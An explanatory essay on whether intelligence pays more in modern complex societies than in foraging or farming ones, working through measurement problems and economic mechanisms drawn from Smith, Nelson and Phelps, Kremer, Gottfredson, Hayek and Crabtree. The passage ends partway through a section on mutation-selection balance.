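# Does intelligence pay more in modern societies than in earlier ones?

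## What the claim says, and which comparison tests it

The claim is that intelligence gives a person a bigger advantage over others in complex societies, with their cities, markets and large organisations, than it did in foraging or farming societies. Complexity here means the number of interacting, changing and unfamiliar elements a person has to handle in a task. The claim matters for the history of inequality. Some people also take it as a hint about artificial intelligence, because if complex societies favour the more capable, more capable machines might gain disproportionate influence in them.

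*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) includes a version of the claim among its 25 numbered conclusions, stating that the practical advantages of a higher IQ grow as life settings become more complex. Linda Gottfredson, an education researcher at the University of Delaware, drafted the statement for the Wall Street Journal during the public dispute over the book *The Bell Curve*. She invited 131 academics to sign it. Of the 100 who answered in time, 52 signed and 48 declined, though only 7 declined because they thought the statement did not represent the mainstream. The idea was therefore respectable among intelligence researchers in 1994, but their signatures don't test it. Gottfredson wrote that a high IQ is generally necessary in the professions and management, a considerable advantage in crafts, clerical work and police work, and less of an advantage in unskilled work.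 These examples all come from jobs in one kind of economy, and none involve foragers or medieval peasants.

### What the tests measure

Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is how well a person reasons, learns and solves unfamiliar problems, as far as tests can measure it. In a statement strongly defending these tests, Gottfredson acknowledges that they do not measure creativity, character or personality.

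Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Gottfredson puts about 3% of Americans above 130, which is two standard deviations above the average.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and statisticians call the common component they extract from this pattern the general factor, or *g*. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which uses data from a very large British health study, reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 between its four tests. The tests' loadings, meaning their correlations with *g*, are 0.53, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.79, ignoring a minus sign on a timed test where a higher score means slower performance. Squaring a loading gives the share of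 that test's variance that *g* accounts for. The four squares average 40%, and the remaining 60% is specific skill and noise. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60% as the typical range for *g*'s share.

Nobody is sure why the tests correlate. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* calls *g* a universal finding and notes that two different sets of tests rank people in much the same order, but treats the cause as a mystery. Most models take *g* to be a real attribute that causes test performance. The rival view is that *g* is a consequence of performance, a summary of how people did. A study of returns can mostly ignore this dispute, since it needs only a stable ranking of people. But if *g* is only a summary of several skills, hunting and office work might reward different mixtures of them, and a test that resembles school could measure one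 mixture much better than the other.

### The return and the level

The return to ability is the change in some outcome, such as income, that goes with one more standard deviation of cognitive ability within one society. For each society we can write:

log outcome = *a* + *b* × ability

Ability is measured in standard deviations above or below that society's own average. The intercept *a* is the level, which is how well the average member does. The slope *b* is the return to ability. Because the outcome is in logarithms, a *b* of 0.05 means that one more standard deviation of ability goes with roughly 5% more of the outcome.

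For a sense of real magnitudes, Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015) used a survey of adult skills in 23 countries and found that one standard deviation of numeracy goes with 18% higher wages among workers in their prime. An earlier policy brief from EENEE (2013), a European network of education economists, had the same 18% for 22 countries, and equated a standard deviation with roughly one of the survey's five proficiency levels. (Numeracy is narrower than *g*, so this is a cousin of the return to ability and not quite the thing itself.)

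The claim is that *b* is larger in modern societies than in earlier ones. It implies nothing about *a*. People in rich countries live far better than their ancestors did, and that would be true whether ability paid more now, less, or the same.

A comparison by Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, shows how easy it is to slip from one to the other. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. The comparison works well for Grace's purpose, which is to show that human power comes mostly from knowledge that people share and store up, and from coordination among large numbers of people.

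Comparing Alice, a stone-age genius, with Bob, an average modern person, doesn't show whether the return to intelligence is higher now. If Alice is three standard deviations above her society's average, her log outcome is *a* + 3*b*, using the stone-age values. Bob's is the modern *a*, because he is average, so the modern return doesn't enter the comparison. If Bob does better, the gap in levels is more than three times the stone-age return. This limits the stone-age return only very loosely. If Bob lives twenty times as well as the average stone-age person, and better than Alice too, it follows only that each standard deviation of ability multiplied a stone-age living by less than about 2.7. To compare returns, we would also need an average person from Alice's society and a genius from Bob's.

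Grace discusses the genius on Bob's street in a separate remark. She writes that geniuses of the 21st century live basically like people of average intelligence, "give or take". This suggests that the modern return to intelligence is small, at least judging by how people live. (She supports the remark with some evidence on incomes and influence, which bears mainly on the argument about AI.) But the remark only roughly indicates the modern slope, and testing the claim also requires the slope among foragers, which could be even smaller.

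### Percentages, amounts and correlations

Even if we had both slopes, the answer could still depend on the scale. In the table's invented country, farm incomes average 100, city incomes average 1,000, and one standard deviation of ability adds 5% to income in both places. The last row lowers the city's return to 2%.

| | Average income | Income one standard deviation up | Proportional gain | Absolute gain |
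|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 100 | 105 | 5% | 5 |
| City | 1,000 | 1,050 | 5% | 50 |
| City, lower return | 1,000 | 1,020 | 2% | 20 |

Ability raises income by the same percentage on the farm and in the first city, but by ten times as much money in the city. In the last row, the city's return to ability is lower than the farm's as a percentage but four times as large in money. A society ten times richer will show the larger absolute gain unless its proportional return is below a tenth of the poorer society's, so comparing absolute amounts nearly settles the question before anyone looks at data.

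The claim concerns an advantage over other people in the same society, so the proportional return seems the better measure. Absolute amounts still matter for some decisions. A farm family deciding whether a clever child should move to town will weigh the 50, not the 5%, against the cost of the move.

Choosing a scale is even harder when the outcome has a ceiling, as survival does at 100%. Suppose half of all children survive in an old village, and 55% survive if their parents' ability is one standard deviation higher. In a modern town, the same difference in ability raises survival from 99% to 99.5%. The number of survivors rises by 10% in the village and by about 0.5% in the town, while the number of deaths falls by a tenth in the village and by half in the town. Ability therefore has a larger effect in the village if we count survivors and in the town if we count deaths, and neither way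 of counting is wrong.

Many studies report a correlation instead of a slope, and one can change while the other stays the same. The correlation between ability and log income equals the slope *b* multiplied by the spread of ability and divided by the spread of log income. With ability in standard deviations, a *b* of 0.05 and a spread of log income of 0.5, the correlation is 0.10. If insurance, irrigation and fairer inheritance laws halved the spread of log income without changing *b*, the correlation would double to 0.20. Ability would explain more of the variation in income because luck would explain less, but an extra standard deviation of ability would still raise income by about 5%. The slope can also rise while the correlation stays the same, which happens if all differences in log income grow in the same proportion.

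### An advantage in what, and for whom

Researchers usually measure income because modern states and surveys record it. But foragers earn no wages, and even in a modern economy wages are only part of the benefit of ability. Stijepic (2020), in *Employment effects of skills around the world*, found that people who score one standard deviation higher in numeracy are 8.4 percentage points more likely to have a job, on average across 32 countries. EENEE's 18% covers only people aged 35 to 54 who already work full time, so it leaves out any effect of ability on getting full-time work.

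Survival and number of offspring are a second measure, and the natural one for evolutionary questions. This measure can give a different result from income, because a society could pay its most able members well while they raise fewer children than their neighbours.

A third measure is rank. Every society has a top and a bottom, so a richer society doesn't automatically score higher on this measure, which makes it useful for comparing societies as different as a foraging band and a modern state. Rank can mislead in other ways, though. Gottfredson (2001), in *g, Jobs, and Life*, reports that the average IQ of the people in an occupation correlates at 0.8 to 0.9 with the occupation's prestige. These are averages over whole occupations, which hide the differences among people in the same job. By Gottfredson's figures, even the middle half of an occupation's applicants typically spans 15 to 20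 IQ points, so the link between IQ and standing must be a good deal weaker for individuals.

Power over others is different from rank. The head of a village of two hundred and the president of a large country both hold the top rank, but the president commands far more people. If able people were equally likely to reach the top in both places, the return to intelligence in rank would be the same, but the return in power would be greater in the large country. Arguments about AI tend to be about power, while most of the evidence is about wages.

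A private return is what an able person gains from their own ability, and a shared return is what that ability yields to everyone else. If a farmer works out how to keep grain dry through a wet winter and the neighbours copy the method by spring, the whole village eats better and the farmer is hardly ahead of anyone. In the equation, the discovery has raised *a* and left *b* almost unchanged. Grace's account of human success is largely of this kind. In her view, a person twice as clever as anyone else would own a larger share of the technology that everybody can buy, not technology twice as good. Intelligence might therefore produce nearly all of a society's wealth while its intelligent members gain little extra. Conversely, a brilliant lawyer who wins a case by outarguing the other side may gain a great deal personally and add nothing to other people's wealth.

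### Two settings or two dates

Gottfredson compares professions with unskilled jobs in the same period, which is like comparing a city with a village in the same year. The historical claim compares two dates, so supporting it with same-period comparisons requires an extra assumption.

If cities pay more for ability than farms do, a country's overall return to ability should rise as its people move from farms to cities. This reasoning assumes that farms today pay for ability about as much as farms did in the past. A farmer in a rich country now handles loans, machinery, regulations and price forecasts, so today's countryside may be a poor guide to the countryside of 1700. Cities may also have changed villages by buying their crops or drawing away their people.

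Intelligence tests date only from the early twentieth century, so researchers have to use substitutes for earlier periods. They can test foragers and small farmers who are alive now, or they can follow the skill premium, the pay of skilled or schooled workers relative to unskilled ones, for which wage records go back centuries. The premium is an indirect measure, because a guild that limits the number of apprentices can push it up without any change in what ability earns.

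Some comparisons between periods don't address the returns to intelligence. The blog post *How minimal is our intelligence?* discusses whether the first cities could be built only once a more intelligent species had evolved, which concerns average ability rather than how much a clever individual gained.

### How a false difference can appear

Noncognitive skills are traits such as persistence, sociability and leadership that reasoning tests do not measure. If people with higher test scores also tend to be more persistent, a study that omits persistence will attribute some of its effect on earnings to intelligence. Suppose one standard deviation of intelligence raises earnings by 5%, one standard deviation of persistence raises them by 10%, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.3. The study would estimate the return to intelligence at about 8%. If the economy changed so that persistence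 raised earnings by 20%, the estimate would rise by more than a third, to about 11%, even though the true return to intelligence was still 5%.

Sorting means that able people move to the places or jobs that pay more. Kelly's *The Smartest People On the Move?* summarises a study that followed Americans over time. Among those who began in the countryside, the ones who stayed scored at the 46th percentile of cognitive ability and the ones who moved to city centres scored at the 57th. That gap is modest, roughly 4 IQ points, but it can greatly distort the estimated return to ability when incomes differ widely between places. In the invented country with its tenfold income gap between farm and city, suppose each standard deviation of ability raises the chance of living in the city by ten percentage points. A researcher who pools everyone will then find a return of about 32%, although ability adds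 only 5% in each place. One can defend the 32% as the return in the country as a whole, since ability helped people reach the city, but not as the return within either place.

Comparing the slopes within each place avoids that error but leaves a subtler one. Suppose the people who leave the village for the city are both able and ambitious. The clever people who stay are then unusually unambitious and earn little more than their neighbours, while the clever people in the city are ambitious too. The city's slope will look steeper than the village's even if both places would pay any given person in the same way.

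Restricted range is a related problem, which arises when a study covers only people who have already passed some filter. Jobs are a strong filter. The median IQ of applicants runs from about 87 for factory packers to 120 for attorneys, according to Gottfredson, and the range is narrower among those hired than among those who apply. If a correlation is 0.50 in the whole population and selection on ability halves the spread of ability, the correlation in the remaining group falls to about 0.28. Selection on ability alone leaves the slope unchanged. But if employers select on ability and persistence together, the slope flattens, because the lower scorers they hire are then the more persistent ones, which partly makes up for their lower ability. Comparing a study of everybody in a foraging camp with a study of attorneys would therefore make the modern return to intelligence look too small.

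Average test scores also rose over the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* puts the rise at about three points a decade for full-scale IQ, with larger gains in reasoning about new problems than in acquired knowledge. Recent studies have found scores level or falling in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, among other places. Three points a decade for fifty years makes 15 points, or one standard deviation, so an average person at the end of that period would score 115 by the norms of its beginning. A researcher who pooled both generations on the old norms would find higher scores going with higher incomes, and would count fifty years of economic growth as a return to intelligence. Measuring people against their own generation, as the equation above does, avoids this error.

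That remedy assumes that a standard deviation means the same thing at both dates, which may not be true. *To g or Not to g?* describes a continuing dispute over whether the rise in scores reflects a gain in intelligence itself or only in performance on particular kinds of test item, in which case the gains would be "hollow". *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that in Austria scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among the tests weakened. A total score would then be a weaker measure of *g* than it used to be, and the measured return to that score could fall even if the return to *g* did not change.

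The same problem is worse when comparing different peoples. Gottfredson's statement limits its claim of equally accurate prediction to native-born, English-speaking Americans. Someone who has never taken a test may score high or low for reasons that have little to do with reasoning ability. If half the variance in a group's scores is such noise, a true return of 5% appears as about 3.5%. This error makes ability look less useful in the societies where people have the least practice with tests, and so favours the historical claim.

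## Why complex societies might reward intelligence more, or less

In *Of The Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith credits the division of labour with most of the skill and judgement that people bring to their work. But he also thought that the common ploughman generally had a much better understanding than the common town worker, even though towns divided labour more finely than the countryside did.

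In Book I, Chapter X of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith argues that farming takes more skill than most mechanic trades. A man who works brass and iron uses tools and metals that behave nearly the same way every day. A ploughman works with horses or oxen that vary in health, strength and temper, and with soil that varies too. The farmer also has to change plans with the weather. Smith thought a pamphlet of a few pages could explain almost any common mechanic trade, while the many books on farming still did not contain what an ordinary farmer knew. Later in the book, he adds that a man who spends his whole life on a few simple operations "has no occasion to exert his understanding".

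Smith's claim is partly about what the work demands and partly about what it does to the mind. The demands directly affect the return to ability. If ploughing takes constant judgement, a man with better judgement should gain more over his neighbours by ploughing than by making the same brass fitting every day. Smith doesn't draw this conclusion himself; he compares ploughmen with town workers, not clever ploughmen with dull ones. The effect on the mind matters for measuring ability, because if varied work makes people cleverer, an adult's test score is partly a result of the job.

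Smith's example is a problem for the claim that complex societies reward intelligence more, because a society can become more complex while each person's task becomes simpler. A town has more trades and goods than a village, but each worker may have less to think about. Anyone defending the claim has to explain how a society's complexity makes intelligence more useful to the individuals in it.

Smith also noticed that in every country of Europe, for each person who had made a great fortune from small beginnings in farming, at least a hundred had done so in trade and manufactures. He took this as a sign that wages and profits were higher in towns. It also suggests that people had more opportunity to rise in towns, but it isn't evidence that the cleverest people were the ones who rose. Smith blamed much of the towns' advantage on guild rules that kept competitors out. He had heard that country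 labourers in China and India ranked above most artisans and earned more, and he thought the same would probably happen everywhere without such rules.

### Learning faster when methods change

The work of Smith's ploughman is varied, but it varies in much the same ways as his grandfather's did. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, considered what happens when methods change. They ranked jobs by how much adaptation to change the work requires. They put running a power saw and diagnosing a fault in a car near the bottom, because the decisions in such work stay much the same over time. Managing production while technology improves ranks much higher.

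Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American farming, where better educated farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They argued that these farmers could tell promising ideas from bad ones, so trying something new was less risky for them. It made sense for a less educated farmer to wait until an educated friend had tried the innovation successfully. Nelson and Phelps admitted that some of the pattern might come from family background, since prosperous and forward-looking families could also afford more schooling.

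In one model of how technology spreads, education shortens the delay before a person adopts a new method. Someone who adopts everything five years before a neighbour has a lead of about 10% if methods improve by 2% a year, and about 0.5% if they improve by 0.1% a year.

The second model makes the speed of improvement depend on how far behind a person is. Let *T* be the productivity of the best methods known, and *A* the productivity of the methods a person actually uses:

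rate of change of *A* = *p* × (*T* − *A*)

The person closes a fraction *p* of the gap each year, while *T* grows at rate *g*. If *p* is high, *A* at first grows faster than *T*, but the gap then shrinks and there is less to catch up on. In the long run *A* also grows at rate *g*. Its yearly increase is then *gA*, which must equal *p*(*T* − *A*), and rearranging gives

*A* / *T* = *p* / (*p* + *g*)

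The table compares a person who closes 5% of the gap each year with one who closes 6%.

| Yearly growth of the best methods | Share reached at *p* = 0.05 | Share reached at *p* = 0.06 | Faster learner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.8% | 86.2% | 88.2% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 5.0% |

With growth of 2% a year, there are always new methods to learn, and the quicker learner stays 5% ahead. In a stagnant village, the slower learner eventually learns nearly everything there is to know, so the quicker one, who may have learned it years earlier, has no lasting advantage.

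Historical growth rates suggest that this difference could be large. Huffman and Orazem (2004), in *The Role of Agriculture and Human Capital in Economic Growth*, report that world output per person grew by about 0.02% a year from the first century to 1700, and by about 0.8% a year over the next three centuries. Output per person probably understates progress before 1700, because some of the improvement went into feeding a larger population. Even so, total output grew by less than 0.1% a year, since population grew by only about 0.06%. On these figures, the advantage of closing 6% of the gap instead of 5% would have been under 0.3% before 1700 and about 2.4% since.

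These are long-run averages for the world, and a particular village could change much faster for a while. Suppose a new crop arrives that can eventually raise a farmer's output by 10%, and nothing else changes. After ten years, the faster learner has achieved about 45% of the gain and the slower one about 39%, so the faster learner produces roughly half a percent more. The lead then fades. Learning speed gives a large advantage throughout a lifetime only if new methods keep arriving.

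Nelson and Phelps wrote about education. Extending their argument by treating *p* as a measure of intelligence seems reasonable, since learning quickly is part of what people mean by intelligence, but *p* would also depend on schooling, savings and willingness to take risks. Nelson and Phelps also noted that innovators show others what works, so society may gain more from innovators than they gain themselves. A large company may also assign its scientists to follow new technology. Other employees can then use better methods without working out which ones to adopt, although top managers still have to judge the scientists' proposals.

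The economist Theodore Schultz broadened the argument from new technology to any change that leaves people's existing plans out of date. In *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974) and an article of the same title a year later, he treated schooling as something that helps people adjust. If the price of wheat falls, for example, a farmer may need to switch crops, and loses money until the switch is complete. Klein and Cook (2006), in *T.W. Schultz and the Human-Capital Approach to Entrepreneurship*, explain that Schultz counted farmers, housewives, students and university presidents as entrepreneurs because they all reallocate their resources when conditions change. The ability to adjust is worth more when changes are larger, because there is more to gain from responding well.

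Schultz's version weakens the contrast between a stagnant village and a modern city. A village with unchanging methods can still have droughts, wars and swings in the price of grain, and farmers who respond well to these will do better. But the village lacks a steady supply of new methods. Huffman and Orazem argue that where technology and relative prices stay the same, what a farmer learns over the years keeps its value, and experience is a better investment than schooling. When methods change, old knowledge loses value, and skill at finding and judging new information matters more.

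Klein and Cook point out that this is hard to test because a return to schooling could have two causes. Educated people might earn more because they cope better with change, or because they are more efficient at tasks that never change. To separate the two, researchers have compared farms in places where methods change with farms in places where they don't.

### Linked tasks and costly mistakes

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes another way for small differences in skill to become large differences in pay. The theory is named after the seal that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components, to explode. Many ordinary products also depend, to some degree, on every part working. A company with an excellent design and excellent accounting can still fail because of bad marketing.

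Suppose a product requires *n* tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's quality, *q*, is the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean that the worker ruins the product one time in twenty, or always takes 5% off its value. The shares multiply, so if every worker has the same *q*, the finished product keeps *q* to the power *n* of its full value. Kremer also assumes that extra workers can't make up for low quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

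If there is only one task, raising *q* from 0.95 to 0.97 adds about 2% to output. With twenty tasks and twenty equally good workers, output rises by

(0.97 / 0.95)^20 − 1 ≈ 52%

If we ignore capital, each worker's wage also rises by 52%. Capital makes wages rise more, because it is profitable to give expensive equipment to people who are less likely to waste it. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital, wages rise by about 87%.

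Kremer shows that competition brings workers of equal quality together in the same firms. A firm that already has nineteen careful workers loses more from a careless twentieth than a firm of careless workers does, so it will offer a careful worker higher pay. This could explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at ordinary banks.

Most of the 52% would remain without this matching, because each mistake wastes the work of twenty people. If a worker with a *q* of 0.97 replaces one of twenty workers whose *q* is 0.95, the team's output rises by about 2.1%. That output pays for twenty wages, so the improvement is worth about 42% of one wage.

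Whether this model supports the historical claim depends on how many steps factory and farm work each have, and how easily people can recover from a mistake. Kremer argues that higher-skill workers use technologies with more tasks, and points out that household production and small firms dominate in developing countries. If modern production generally has longer chains of tasks, it should pay more for quality. But *n* counts tasks, not workers, and a farmer who ploughs, sows, weeds, harvests and stores a crop also depends on a chain of tasks. If there are twenty steps and the farmer's quality at each rises from 0.95 to 0.97, the harvest grows by the same 52%.

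Quality in this sense also differs from intelligence. Avoiding mistakes may depend as much on care and sobriety as on reasoning, and the model does not specify how much *q* rises with one standard deviation of ability. Employers also have to recognise quality before they can pay for it. When they can't observe it well, as Kremer discusses, matching becomes imperfect and some of the benefit of a good worker goes to colleagues.

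### Larger organisations and audiences

The best workers have better colleagues in Kremer's model, and more subordinates in the earlier models he summarises, by Sherwin Rosen, Robert Lucas and others. In these earlier models, a manager's skill multiplies what subordinates produce, people above some level of skill become managers, and abler managers supervise larger groups. If one manager gets 1% more out of each subordinate than another would, that adds a twentieth of one worker's output in a group of five, but the output of fifty workers in a group of five thousand.

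Rosen's 1981 analysis of superstars applies similar reasoning to performers and others who can serve a large market at little extra cost. Before recordings, a slightly better singer could fill only one hall a night, so people elsewhere listened to someone else. Once listeners everywhere can buy the same recording, most may choose the better singer, who then earns far more for being slightly better, while the singers they used to hear lose listeners.

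Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier carried the argument over to chief executives in 2008. In their model, the largest firms compete for the most talented executives, because a given improvement in management is worth more in a larger firm. If one candidate would raise profits by 0.1% more than another, the difference is worth 1,000 dollars a year to a firm with a million dollars in profits, and a million dollars to a firm with a billion. Executive pay can therefore rise steeply as firms grow, even if the executives are no more talented than before. (How well this fits the pay of actual executives is a separate question.)

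Huffman and Orazem suggest that a skilled person may run into limited demand for their skill sooner on a farm than in a large business, and that farms offer fewer opportunities to specialise and coordinate tasks. A brilliant farmer with a few fields can improve only those fields, though a landlord with many tenants has more scope.

The scale argument seems strong to me for the people at the very top, but much weaker for everyone else, because large organisations have few top positions. In a village of 200, four or five people are more than two standard deviations above the average in intelligence, and any of them has a fair chance of becoming its head. In a country of 50 million, more than a million people are that far above the average, and almost none of them can lead the country. A larger society can therefore offer much greater rewards at the top while giving each able person less chance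 of getting there, so the average return to ability across the whole population might not rise much.

### Gottfredson's argument from task complexity

By the 1990s psychologists had extensive data on how well mental tests predict performance at work. In her 1997 paper *Why g Matters*, Gottfredson used these data to defend the claim from her 1994 statement, arguing that intelligence is essentially the ability to deal with complexity. She restated the argument in 2001, comparing life to a battery of mental tests because jobs and everyday activities, like tests, differ in how heavily they depend on *g*.

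Gottfredson uses studies of what workers actually do to answer the objection that employers may want clever people for prestige, even if the work doesn't require them. She analysed ratings of most American occupations from around 1970 and found ten dimensions along which jobs differ. The most important was overall complexity, which included using many sources of information, processing information and making decisions. In a separate study of 140 jobs in the petrochemical industry, the dimension that best distinguished the jobs included learning new procedures quickly and dealing with unexpected situations. These skills are close to what Nelson and Phelps meant by adaptation to change.

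Gottfredson's other evidence is about job performance. She reports that the correlation between people's test scores and how well they later do the job, called the test's validity, ranges from about 0.2 to 0.8 in civilian jobs, with an average near 0.5 and higher values in more complex jobs. Experience and psychomotor ability (skill in coordinating movement), by contrast, predicted performance less well in more complex jobs.

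These validities are corrected for imperfect measurement and for the restricted range of ability among people who get hired. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had often corrected too much for restricted range, and put the average validity of cognitive tests at about 0.3. Test scores account for 25% of the variation in job performance if the validity is 0.5, but only 9% if it is 0.3. The lower estimate implies that intelligence matters much less at work, but it doesn't by itself refute the claim that validity rises with job complexity, because the average could fall while the difference between simple and complex jobs remained.

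The return to ability depends on how much workers' output varies, as well as on validity. Suppose that in a simple job the standard deviation of output is 20% of the average, and the validity is 0.2. A worker one standard deviation higher in ability then produces about 4% more. If in a complex job the standard deviation is 50% and the validity is 0.4, the gain is 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the return can rise faster than validity as work becomes more complex. The gain is in output, and the worker may have to share it with the employer and customers.

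Gottfredson used a survey of American adults' ability to use everyday documents to extend the argument beyond work. Adding up a bank deposit slip was one of the easier tasks, and using a calculator to find the cost of carpeting a room was one of the hardest. A task's difficulty depended mostly on how much information people had to match, infer or ignore, rather than on its vocabulary. If modern life contains many such tasks, ability could matter even for people with simple jobs.

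Small differences in success rates may also compound. In the late 1960s, the American military admitted men whose test scores, equivalent to an IQ of about 80 to 85, would normally have disqualified them. Most of them succeeded at each stage of training and service, at rates not much lower than other recruits' rates. Gottfredson argues that looking at each stage separately understates the effect of ability on a whole career. As in Kremer's chain of tasks, the probabilities multiply. If 98% of one group and 95% of another pass each of six stages, about 89% of the first group and 74% of the second pass all six.

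This is good evidence that differences in ability matter more in some modern tasks than in others, but the historical claim also requires that the typical person's tasks have become more complex. Gottfredson herself suggests that societies may have gradually grouped tasks into occupations that differ widely in their mental demands. A farmer once both planned the year's work and did the digging. If one person now does the planning and another does the digging, the planner's job is more complex than the farmer's was and the digger's is simpler, but the average complexity may not have changed.

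### Ways of managing without being clever

People in modern societies constantly benefit from knowledge they don't have. Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Suppose a major source of tin closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises and people who use tin all over the world use less of it, without needing to know what happened or work out who needs the tin more. Hayek quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them.

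Prices may be the most serious challenge to the idea that complex societies reward intelligence, because they let almost anyone respond sensibly to scarcity. Without them, a person would need great intelligence and a lot of information to work out how scarce tin is. But Hayek also stressed the value of knowing particular circumstances, and mentioned people who make a living by noticing half-empty ships or differences in prices between places. A price system therefore still rewards those who are quickest to notice that a price is wrong.

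Tools can have a similar effect. Smith observed that inventing certain machines must have taken deep thought and a long time, but that a young man could learn to build them with a few weeks of lessons, perhaps a few days. People who could never have invented the machine could then benefit from the inventor's intelligence. Whether a tool changes the return to ability depends on what it does. A plough that doubles everyone's harvest leaves the proportional return unchanged. A thermostat lowers the return if keeping an oven at the right temperature used to take a skilled baker. A spreadsheet might raise it if people who think clearly about a budget get more out of the software.

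Expert help can make intelligence matter less for the people who receive it while raising the incomes of able experts. Patients who see a good doctor rely mostly on the doctor's judgement, so their own intelligence should matter less for survival than it would if they chose their own remedies, though clever patients may still be better at choosing a doctor and following instructions. An able doctor can earn a high income if many patients will pay for good judgement. Rules and standard procedures work like expert advice written down in advance. A clerk who follows a well-designed checklist can avoid errors without being able to explain why each step is there.

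Specialisation also removes decisions from work, as Adam Smith noticed. Someone who performs the same operation all day has few chances to do it more cleverly than the next worker. But specialisation lets people with unusual abilities find work that suits them, so overall it could either raise or lower the rewards for intelligence.

Insurance and welfare make mistakes less costly without making them less common. Suppose an average farmer has a 10% chance each year of a mistake that destroys half the year's income, and an abler farmer has a 6% chance. Without insurance, the average farmer loses an average of 5% of income a year and the abler one loses 3%, a difference of two percentage points. If both pay the same premium for insurance that covers 80% of any loss, the difference shrinks to 0.4 points. An insurer that charges careful farmers less would restore part of the difference. Taxes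 and benefits can likewise reduce the effect of ability on disposable income without changing its effect on wages. Insurance is not new, since relatives who share food after a bad harvest do much the same thing.

### What to expect on farms, in towns and in cities

The table gives the return to ability that each mechanism would produce if it operated alone.

| Mechanism | Farm village with stable methods | Pre-industrial town | Modern city |
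|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of the work | High, because of animals, soil and weather | Low in common trades | Low in narrow jobs, high in jobs with varied problems |
| New methods and shifting conditions | Almost nothing for learning speed, more for coping with shocks | Modest, and higher for merchants facing changing prices | High for as long as methods keep improving |
| Linked tasks | Depends on how many steps a household must get right | Modest in small workshops | High where one mistake wastes many people's work |
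| Scale | Low, except for large landowners | Higher for merchants and masters | Very high for a few people, uncertain for the rest |
| Prices, tools, rules and experts | Few substitutes beyond custom and neighbours to copy, so a higher return | Some substitutes, so a somewhat lower return | Many substitutes, so a lower return, except for those who supply the expertise |
| Insurance and welfare | Some protection from relatives and neighbours | Some protection from guilds or charity | Extensive protection in many countries, so a lower return in final income |

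The theory doesn't fix the relative sizes of these effects, so it can't settle whether the overall return to intelligence is higher in a modern city than in a village. I think changing technology is the strongest argument that modern societies reward intelligence more, because best practice did start to improve much faster, and the model gives a clear reason why this would help quick learners. But this is an argument about change, not complexity. A modern farming district where new seeds arrive every few years should reward quick learning much more than a large city whose trades never changed.

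The other mechanisms should produce different patterns. If scale is the main cause, the extra return should appear mainly among the highest earners and grow with the size of firms and markets. If Gottfredson is right about complexity, ability should also matter more for ordinary workers as their jobs become more demanding. Where people can rely on substitutes for intelligence, such as prices and experts, differences in how well they live should be small even if differences in earnings are large.

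It is harder to predict how much foraging rewards intelligence. Hunters deal with moving animals and changing weather, with no prices or written manuals to consult, so if varied work rewards intelligence, hunting should reward it highly. But hunters whose methods change slowly would gain little from learning new techniques faster, and without a large organisation, a good decision has a smaller effect. If they share the meat, a skilled hunter may not eat much better than anyone else.

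## What intelligence was worth to hunter-gatherers

Even where hunters share their meat, a hunter's judgement could decide whether his children live. Gerald Crabtree, a biologist at Stanford University, argues this in *Our Fragile Intellect*, published in two parts in *Trends in Genetics* in 2012. He writes that a hunter-gatherer who failed to work out how to get food or shelter probably died, along with his children, while a Wall Street executive who made a similar mistake would receive a substantial bonus. He argues that farming and city life weakened selection against poor judgement.

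If Crabtree is right, intelligence raised the number of surviving children more among foragers than it does now, contrary to the claim that complex societies favour the intelligent. His best-known conclusion, though, is about average ability. He would bet that an ordinary Athenian of 1000 BC would be among the brightest of Crabtree's colleagues today. That conclusion depends on a genetic argument as well as on stronger selection among foragers.

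He first estimates how many genes intelligence depends on. Men have only one X chromosome, so no second copy compensates for a harmful mutation on it, and the effects are easier to see. Of the 818 protein-coding genes on the X chromosome, about 215 (26%) cause intellectual or emotional disability when they mutate. The share is about 10% if we count only the 86 that researchers had characterised. Applying these shares to all 19,586 human genes gives roughly 2,000 to 5,000 genes.

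Each gene acquires about one harmful mutation per 100,000 generations, so with 2,000 to 5,000 genes, one child in 20 to 50 is born with a new one. Over 3,000 years, or 120 generations, this adds up to 2.4 to 6 mutations per person, which Crabtree gives as two or more.

He has no number for the strength of selection. He argues that it must once have been extraordinary, because it had to keep thousands of genes in working order, and that it weakened when people could rely on a supportive community. He names this as the most important assumption that could be wrong.

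### How much selection would have to weaken

The figure of 2.4 to 6 mutations is correct only if selection removes none of them. Let *U* be the number of new harmful mutations per child, *N* the average number that a person carries, and *s* the fraction by which each one reduces a carrier's surviving children. Then, roughly,

change in *N* per generation = *U* − *sN*

and *N* settles at *U*/*s*. Geneticists call this mutation–selection balance. As *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* explains, it could account for why people still differ in intelligence even if selection has always favoured it.

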